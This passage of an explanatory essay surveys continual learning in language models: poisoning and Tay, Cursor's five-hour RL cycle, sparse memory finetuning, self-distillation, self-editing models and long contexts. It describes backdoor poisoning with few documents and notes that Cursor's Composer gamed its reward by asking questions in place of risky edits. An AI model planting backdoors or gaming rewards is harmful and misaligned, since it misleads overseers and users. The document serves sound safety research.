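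What Tay learned is much less clear than the story suggests. The company's first statement, which Ingram quotes, pointed to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But a press report from the time in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of failures by AI systems, found that many of the nastiest posts were users' own words. Anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post what followed, which requires no learning. A later account in the same database claims that Tay also absorbed some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. The public accounts do not settle whether this happened through a change in the weights, a store of phrases that the software reused, or the context of the conversation. Tay is good evidence that people will organise to corrupt a chatbot that responds to what they tell it, but poor evidence about gradient updates.

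### How few bad documents it takes

Much better evidence comes from a controlled experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

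The team wanted models that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each poisoned document contained up to a thousand characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

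They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

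Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the backdoor.

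If this carries over to learning from users, a few hundred conversations could be enough to plant a backdoor, no matter how many honest customers the service had. An attacker could write them from a handful of accounts, without having to get text onto a website that a developer might later copy. The result may not carry over, however. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, the behaviours were simple, and the attackers controlled whole training documents, whereas a user of a live service might control only the prompt and a reaction to the answer. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-weight model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

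A fixed model can also contain a backdoor, because its developer trained it on text from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. But fixed weights give the defender time to look for it. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then examine both the dataset and the finished model. A system that updated itself after each conversation would learn from the attacker's text and use it in live answers before the defender could examine either. For weights that all customers share, I think this chance to inspect is one of the best reasons to keep training separate from use. With a personal adapter, users could mostly harm only themselves, although a malicious document they asked the assistant to read might still do damage.

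### Knowing which version is in use

If the weights changed with every conversation, the model in use would also no longer be the one that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay gives the example of a government evaluator, who reports on a model on the assumption that the same model will be deployed.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights fixed. A bank that builds software on a language model tests its prompts against a particular version, such as GPT-4-0613. If the software misreads a contract on Monday, the bank's engineers need the same weights on Tuesday to find out why. If a new version turns out worse, the provider can restore the old one. Testing, debugging and rollback would all be harder if every customer had a separate, constantly changing adapter.

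This is a strong argument for testing every change before it reaches customers, but not for any particular update schedule. How often a provider can update a model depends on how long the tests take. Automated tests can finish within hours, but experts who probe a model for help with biological weapons, asking harder questions as they go, need much longer. A provider could therefore update a model several times a day and check each version for coding errors, but could not have experts fully examine each one.

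### What providers do instead

Providers mostly learn from use in batches, by training new versions on collected feedback. According to the essay on learning on the job, AI companies are "throwing away the most valuable data", meaning the data from their models' real work. That is too strong for companies that use conversations in later training, but even their users have to wait for a new version to benefit.

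The wait between releases has shortened at some companies. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (roughly, "Why do AI model releases keep coming?"), counted the flagship releases of 2026. Anthropic went from one every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second half, up to September, while OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. Many of the new models were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing one, and the time between entirely new flagships barely changed. A short interval between releases is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anything users said affected the weights.

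### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The nearest documented exception is Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer, described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Cursor first used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting edits.

Each five-hour cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training uses them to adjust all of the model's weights, not just an adapter. The company then runs automated tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline.

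Cursor updates its model quickly because reinforcement learning works best when the model in training is the one that produced the data, so that the rewards reflect its present behaviour. Training on older data is more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that they need large batches to see progress. Cursor therefore never updates the model on one programmer's feedback alone.

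The company measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions given to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest and reported by the company itself, which does not give starting rates, numbers of users, margins of error or the number of cycles that produced them. They show that learning from live use can help a specialised product, but not how large the gains would be if the cycle ran for a year.

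Cursor also ran into reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the job better. The company originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Discarded examples carried no negative reward, so training made invalid calls more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures. In a subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less often until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

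Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, since people who want working code will complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for the clarifying questions, which seem polite in any single conversation. The problem showed up only in the statistics, and people had to be watching them to catch it.

Programming suits this method unusually well. Programmers usually react to Composer's output within an hour, and whether they keep an edit is a fair sign of its quality. Medical or legal advice may give no comparable sign for months, if ever. Cursor also still releases larger, named versions. It built Composer 2.5 on the same open model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. This suggests that the new version started again from that model rather than from the latest five-hour update.

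No frontier provider is publicly known to have done the same with a general-purpose model by late 2026. OpenAI was still releasing numbered versions in November. The weekly newsletter *AI #196* records the release of Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 with a model card, the developer's description of a model and its tests. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Some people online wondered whether the company knew something that others did not, but both remarks were about the difficulty of a research problem, and neither described a product that updates its weights from use. Small unannounced updates between numbered versions remain possible, because providers disclose little about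 how often they change a model already in service.

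## How far has research on learning in the weights come?

Research has gone further than the products. Since 2025, several groups have put new facts or skills into a language model's weights with much less forgetting than ordinary training causes. Most used models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and their sequences of updates ranged from three skills to fewer than two thousand paragraphs. A popular chat service that learned from every conversation would have to learn from more than two thousand conversations on its first day.

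### Replay, penalties and added capacity

Replay mixes examples of old material into the training on new material. Alternating between the two examples in the two-weight model was a simple case of it. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that keep real examples, generate imitations of them, or store the network's internal responses to them. Replay has the best record at scale. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* combined a small share of the original text with a fresh rise in the learning rate, and models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new text with almost no loss on the old. But the replayed examples have to cover everything worth keeping, and old web text would probably not protect a model's refusals. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark on which training on one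 task after another eroded instruction following and safety training as well as general ability.

Penalty methods do without the old data and make important weights expensive to change. In the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, training on the new task minimises

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

Here w*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight. The penalty pulls a weight toward its old value more strongly when F_i is larger, and has no effect when F_i is zero. In the two-weight model, the old answer depended only on the first weight, so F = (1, 0), and the penalised loss is lowest at (1, −1), where the model gets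 both examples right. The weights of a language model can't be divided so neatly between tasks, because most of them contribute to many tasks. The formula also treats each weight separately, although two weights may matter only in combination. The penalties accumulate with each task, so the model gradually becomes less able to learn.

Other methods give new material its own weights. Progressive networks add new units for each task and freeze the earlier ones, and training a separate adapter for each task works the same way. The old weights cannot change, so the old abilities remain available whenever the software switches the new parts off. It is hard to know which parts to switch on or off, because a customer's question isn't labelled with the adapter it needs. If the software instead adds all the adapters together, they can interfere with one another just as ordinary updates do.

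### Sparse memory finetuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, combined extra capacity with a rule for choosing which part of it to change. They object to replay because a model would have to rehearse more and more material as its experience grew.

Their method needs a model with a memory layer. In an ordinary language model, the feedforward part of each layer applies all its weights to every token. In the twelfth of the model's 22 layers, the team replaced this part with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of trainable weights. For every token, the layer runs four searches in parallel, each of which compares the model's current internal state with the keys and finds the 32 best matches. The layer then passes on a weighted mixture of the matching values. The slots don't contain readable notes,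 so an operator can't open one and find the accountant's financial year in it.

Training only the slots that a new text activates is not enough, because some of them also help with grammar and other general work. The software therefore ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

score(i) = (slot i's share of all lookups in this batch) × log[(B + 1) / (b_i + 1)]

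B is a collection of 1,000 batches of general text, and b_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot that all 1,000 batches use gets a score of zero, because log(1001/1001) = 0. For a slot that only nine use, the logarithm is about 4.6. The gradient step changes the 500 slots with the highest scores, which are 0.05% of the table, and no other weights in the model. In the damage formula, this ranking keeps the overlap between new and old material small.

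In the main experiment, the team trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, using a batch of 64 paraphrases for each. They then tested its older knowledge on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with a low-rank adapter, and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which taught the model at least as much. In a second experiment, the team trained the model on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence. With the sparse method, it again learned the new material as well as it did with the other methods, and forgot less.

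The comparison was reasonably fair. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately, and sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same optimiser. When they trained every slot that the new text activated, without the ranking, forgetting returned, so the choice of slots matters. But the model started with little knowledge. At learning rates too low to teach the ordinary version anything, it scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. A model that size also has few of the more complicated abilities, such as writing working software, that a provider would worry about losing.

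The method also depends on a memory layer that few released models have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that had already finished pretraining. It reports that the models learned rapidly on factual questions with minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights taught them little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly tested facts, which software can also look up in documents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the larger goal is for systems such as coding agents to improve with experience.

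### Self-distillation

Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash used facts much better when they were in its context than after fine-tuning on them. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to train a model. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output of a teacher model. Here the same model is both student and teacher. As the student it sees only a question, and as the teacher it also sees an expert's answer, called a demonstration.

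The student writes an answer of its own. At each token, the software compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible next tokens, and a gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In symbols, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

L(w) = E_{y ~ p_w(·|x)} [log p_w(y | x) − log p(y | x, d)]

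Here x is the question, d is the demonstration and y is an answer that the student wrote. The loss is zero when the two distributions agree. If we treated the accountant's correction as a demonstration, the student might favour "January" where the teacher favoured "April". The step would shift probability from one word to the other and leave the rest of the sentence, on which they agreed, almost alone. (In practice, the team got the best results from a variant that swaps the two distributions in the formula.)

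Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce the expert's exact words, including differences in style that are irrelevant to the task. Researchers call training on the model's own current output "on-policy", and reinforcement learning works this way too. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far each approach moved a model from its original behaviour on a tool-use task. The fine-tuned model ended up 1.26 nats away, and the teacher was 0.68 nats away. The teacher solved every example, compared with 42% for the model without demonstrations.

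They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, on three skills in turn: calling software tools, answering chemistry questions and answering medical questions. With self-distillation, the model improved at each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved on to the next.

In another experiment, the model learned from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. Some questions were directly about the articles, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

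| How the model received the articles | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article placed in the context | 91% | 100% |

This is the best evidence so far that training can teach a model facts it can use rather than just repeat. It doesn't show whether a model can accumulate facts over time, though, because the model learned the whole collection as one task.

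Self-distillation can only be as good as the model's in-context learning. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 percentage points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. That trend is encouraging for frontier models, although three model sizes are too few to extrapolate very far. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and two and a half times the computation. It also required good demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

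They also report a small fault. The teacher, which was given a text, sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text...", and the student learned to use the phrase even when it had no text. They suppressed this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer, which they describe as a makeshift solution.

Self-distillation has had mixed results on models that reason at length before answering. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with no worked reasoning in the data. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with self-distillation and fell to 23.5% with fine-tuning. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines cases in which self-distillation fails, and links them to the suppression of "forking" at points where a line of reasoning could go in different directions.

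### Models that write their own training material

Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and conclusions for its own fine-tuning. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write better ones. Their method, SEAL, has the model produce a "self-edit", which can contain training text and settings such as the learning rate. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed training procedure.

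SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each. The software then tests each copy on questions about the passage, without showing the passage again. In the outer loop, the software keeps the self-edits whose copies did well and trains the original model to write more like them.

One experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The team gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 11 puzzles for practice and 8 for testing, and generated five self-edits for each test puzzle. After SEAL's training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20%) before it. With no adaptation, the model solved none of the test puzzles. The improvement is clear, but the sample was small and favourable, because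 the team had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the best possible training settings.

The other experiment is closer to the accountant's problem. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 33% of questions about unseen passages correctly, and training on the passages themselves barely helped. SEAL's self-edits raised the figure to about 47%. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages. The method is also slow, because evaluating each self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model.

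Better training text seems to make individual facts more usable. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models and tracked those facts through 20 to 100 later updates. Models trained on the bare statement of a fact could mostly just recite it. Training on varied restatements reduced the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4.

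### Weights that change at different speeds

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google propose weights that change more slowly than the context but never become fixed. Their "continuum memory system" is a chain of small networks, each of which updates at its own interval. One might change every few hundred tokens and another every few million:

w_k changes only at steps t = C_k, 2C_k, 3C_k, …

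C_k is the interval for network k. The fast networks adapt to the current text and the slow ones retain older material, so a new example does not immediately affect everything the model has learned. The team's Hope architecture combines a chain of these networks with a component that learns how to adjust its own updates.

The experiments compare Hope with standard language models and test whether more levels of memory help with long documents. They also explore adapting an existing pretrained model into a continual learner. But the largest version of Hope that the team trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. A slow network also still changes eventually, so the design delays interference and may reduce it, but doesn't rule it out.

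The same group's sleep framework, which Google Research announced on 27 October 2026, periodically stops taking in new material to consolidate recent learning into longer-lasting weights. I think this is attractive both for its biological parallel and because the pause between learning and use gives the developer an obvious time to test the new weights.

A third approach updates weights quickly but does not try to make the changes last. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) treat a long document as training data while the model reads it. The model can look back directly only at a limited window of recent text. For each stretch of text, the software computes the model's error in predicting the next tokens and takes a gradient step on some of the weights. Those weights come to hold a compressed version of the earlier pages.

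Gradient steps on whatever text comes next would often do harm, so the developers use the original training to find starting weights that give good predictions after these steps rather than before them, a method called meta-learning. With 3 billion weights, the model used longer contexts about as well as one that could look back at the entire text, and it ran 2.7 times faster with a context of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at retrieving an exact detail from far back, as one would expect from a compressed record. The software resets the weights before each new document, so the accountant's correction would be gone by the next morning, just as with an ordinary context.

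### The same test for eight methods

These papers use different models, tasks and measures of forgetting, so we can't rank the methods by their headline figures. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, comes closest to a common test. All eight methods started from Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched off, and each had a fixed budget per stage. For the four methods that trained the weights directly, a stage was one pass through 500 examples in batches of 32, or about 16 gradient steps.

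Those four were ordinary fine-tuning, a form of self-distillation, and two methods that learn from the model's own scored answers, GRPO and SDPO. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, makes an answer more probable if it scores above the average of several attempts at the same question. SDPO compares the better and worse answers directly. Two of the other methods rewrote the instructions in the context, and two compressed material into small extra components or temporary weight changes. The comparison did not include SEAL, sparse memory finetuning or Hope, and it predates the sleep framework.

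Its self-distillation also differs from Shenfeld's original, in which the teacher was the model with a demonstration in its context. Here the teacher was the model as it stood at the end of the previous stage. Learning from that earlier model pulls the student back towards its old answers, much as a penalty does, which helps explain the results.

Self-distillation did best on new domains. The model trained first on calling tools, then on questions about financial reports, then on biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, one of the methods that rewrite instructions, raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

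The ranking of methods changed when the model had to replace facts it already knew. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed. They trained the model on these, then tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. GRPO did best among the methods that changed the weights. Its score on changed facts averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model's, with a gain of 6.2 points at the second stage. Self-distillation appeared to damage knowledge that was still correct, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

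Much of that damage was probably an artefact of the data. Many of the "changed facts" were only changes in formatting or list order, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly right answers. The researchers built a cleaner version with stricter filtering and partial credit. In this version, self-distillation left the unchanged facts intact, which removed the most alarming evidence against it, but it didn't learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO, the two methods that learn from scored answers, kept their advantage. Both reached about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained SDPO baseline.

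These differences are small. Each stage of the original test used 50 changed facts, so a gain of 6.2 points is about three questions. Even at the best scores, the model was still wrong about most of the changes.

GRPO's advantage also disappeared when the reward was unreliable. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, presumably because it reinforced answers that had been right by luck. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, although by the end only one future year remained, with 50 reports. Even so, GRPO's failure matters for anyone hoping to train models on users' reactions, which are often unreliable rewards too.

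The researchers conclude that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update. They warn against reading their results as a final ranking, which is sensible given that they used one small model and about 16 gradient steps per stage. One response is to combine methods. *Learning, Fast and Slow* puts task-specific lessons into an optimised context while reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. It reports that, compared with reinforcement learning alone, the combination needed up to three times fewer examples, moved the model up to 70% less from its original behaviour, and left it better able to learn the next task.

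### A model that edited its own weights

All the training methods above rely on gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint of 16 November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues report that a model improved itself without gradients. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to a copy of those weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and a programming environment that blocked gradient calculations. In each session, the model could write code to change the copy and run it up to 20 times to see the effect. It could then submit an edit or withdraw it.

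The model's first successful edit shows how this works. Most of its answers had run out of space before reaching a conclusion, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, u, that separated them. It then reduced what two tables of weights in the eighth layer wrote along that direction by 5%:

W_new = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

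Accuracy on 490 unseen problems, with eight attempts at each, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain is small and only just significant by the team's one-sided test (p = 0.038).

In a second series, the software checked each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions and submitted edits in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

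The best edit simply added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the length limit. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model finished and got the answer right. The edit seems mainly to have made the model less likely to get stuck, which is useful but different from learning a new fact or skill.

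In Fan and colleagues' experiment, each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaced the previous one, so updates did not accumulate. They write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which could give the impression that the model built each improvement on the last. If the sessions were independent, three gains would come out in ascending order by chance one time in six.

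The team also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows in one table of weights with strong noise, so that it solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the right table and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 other tables unnecessarily. The repair raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Accuracy would have reached 55.0% with only the change to the damaged table.

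Smaller versions did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise, which broke them. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this conclusion, but the evidence from self-improvement is weaker. With the same answer length as the others, the largest model too withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions where a shorter answer limit allowed more tests.

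Editing is appealing in practice because it needs only the memory for serving a model, about an eighth of what training with Adam takes. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one GPU. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication as of 26 November.

Related work makes the basic technique more credible, although it used stronger models to edit weaker ones. The Rio Times describes a blog post by Takehi, Khattab and colleagues at MIT, published two weeks before the preprint, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit again stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

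*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested weight edits that taught a model simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and adding seven to a number. Edits by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 86.5% for gradient training on 16 examples. Nearly all of the difference came from the addition task, where gradient training was erratic. On the other five tasks, the two methods' averages were within half a point. That is impressive for a method without gradients, but each task is far narrower than anything a deployed assistant would need to learn.

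### How many updates in a row?

The number of successive updates a model can absorb is a better guide to continual learning than its gain from any single update.

| Method | Model size | Sequence tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in continued pretraining | 10 billion | Planned moves to new text | Almost no loss on the old text |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | 11% loss on older factual questions |
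| Self-distillation, original version | 7 billion | Three skills | Kept the earlier skills |
| Self-distillation, July comparison | 8 billion | Three domains | No final score below its starting level |
| GRPO, July comparison | 8 billion | Three monthly sets of changed facts | Small gains, most answers still wrong |
| Self-editing | 27 billion | None, since each session began afresh | 6.6-point gain from the best edit |

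Forgetting during planned retraining is close to a solved problem for models with 10 billion weights, provided the developer still has suitable old data. When people supply good training material, small models can also store about a thousand separate facts with limited damage, or learn three well-defined skills in turn. These results are an advance on earlier networks that forgot how to add one while learning to add two.

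Revising old knowledge is much less advanced. A model has to replace an outdated fact, update whatever follows from it and leave everything else unchanged, and no method in the July comparison did this well. Learning from unreliable feedback is at a similar stage. Researchers can probably now train the accountant's correction into a moderately sized model so that it answers questions about her financial year correctly. They have not yet shown that the model would still answer them correctly after ten thousand corrections from other people, some of them wrong.

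## Can long contexts and stored notes replace weight updates?

A provider could avoid that problem by leaving the weights alone and keeping all ten thousand corrections as text. Each customer's corrections would stay in her own context or memory store, so another customer's mistake would never reach the accountant. Some researchers expect this to be enough if contexts get longer and models get better at using them. Others think text can't do everything that weight updates do.

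### The argument from longer contexts

Dwarkesh Patel explains the first view well in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though he disagrees with it. He estimates that, during training, models need about a million times as many examples as people do. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care how quickly the model picks things up within a session, and that has been improving. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary. If six months of work fitted into the context, a model might become equally useful without changing its weights.

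Contexts are not yet long enough to hold six months of an accountant's work. In January 2026, Transformer reported that several companies offered contexts of one to two million tokens, and that two million tokens is about 25 novels. Suppose an assistant reads and writes 50,000 tokens of the accountant's work each day. A two-million-token context would be full after 40 working days. Six months would take about six million tokens, which would fit if the context length doubled twice more.

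The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, makes the broader claim that if companies keep scaling their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The experiment by Lampinen and colleagues also gives some support to the view that long contexts can replace weight updates, since a model used documents better when they were in its context than after it was fine-tuned on them.

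However, a model that accepts a long context may not use it well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. If they don't, he doubts that training on office tasks would prepare a model to build a business from scratch. Amodei's explanation also suggests a simpler remedy, training on longer contexts, which would cost more but wouldn't require changing the weights after release.

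### What text may fail to hold

Patel set out his doubts in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce his show, and found it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs". He thought large companies were slow to adopt the models because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were too cautious.

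Patel's 2026 essay adds an argument about storage. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, and this store, called the KV cache, grows with the context. Patel doesn't think a company can keep extending it as the model learns from more users. He points out that people compress what they learn at work instead of storing it word for word, and he thinks this compression helps them apply it to new cases. He also estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve models, which does almost nothing to improve them.

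The storage argument works better against raw transcripts than against notes, which are already compressed. A note such as "Financial year starts in April" takes up very little space. It is harder to write down how an experienced accountant can tell that figures look wrong, because she may not know herself. Patel calls this kind of knowledge tacit. But a model may already have a good deal of general accounting judgement from its original training, in which case it might need only the local facts. The share of a job that consists of local facts probably varies a lot.

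Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees a deeper problem in how models generalize, and told Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer reports that he also agreed with Patel that continual learning is important. If Sutskever is right about generalization, longer contexts won't be enough, and weight updates may not be either. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented celebrities, and after learning "A is B" in its weights, the model still couldn't infer "B is A".

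In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argues that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless for the companies to pay for training environments that teach them to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models won't, he argues, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is not imminent. This argument leaves out systems that learn some things on the job and need preparation for others, such as assistants with memory features. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is less sceptical than Patel, writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models could have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually and stayed near their current level. Patel could still be right about AGI, because a system can change many industries without learning a job as a person does.

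### Measuring improvement from experience

An ordinary test score can't settle this dispute, because a strong model may score well without learning anything during the test. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark that measures the improvement itself. The team came from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI. (The test on Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page is a different one, from Tencent and Fudan University. It gives a model new knowledge in its context, such as the rules of an invented game, and checks whether the model can reason with it.)

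Each task in Continual Learning Bench is a sequence of related items and must meet three criteria. Systems must start well below the maximum score because they lack information that general training can't supply. The items must share a hidden structure that a system can discover and use. The earlier items must provide observations and feedback that help with the later ones. The accountant's questions about her quarters would qualify, since general training can't reveal when her company's financial year begins. Two members of the team reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge carried over between items, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure.

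Researchers can't get the same result by stringing together questions from existing benchmarks. In an August 2026 talk presenting Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Parth Asawa gave the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem probably won't make you much better at the second.

In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The team disguised the names and made the formats inconsistent. The electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, the column for verified purchases is called vrf, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other products. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. If it uses q queries and answers correctly, its reward is

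r = 1 − q/15

A wrong answer earns a reward of zero. Question 8 asks for the number of verified purchases in electronics. A system that remembers the right table and column can find the number with a single query, for a reward of 0.93. A system that starts afresh will probably need two or three exploratory queries to rediscover them. After question 20, the database changes. For example, a second column appears with updated electronics prices, and the old column remains.

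To measure learning, the team runs each system on the same items twice, once stateful and once stateless, with a reset before every item in the stateless run. The gain on item t is the difference between the two rewards:

g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

A difficult item lowers both rewards, and a strong model raises both, so the difference shows how much the earlier experience helped. To compare tasks with different scales, the team divides the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

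normalized gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

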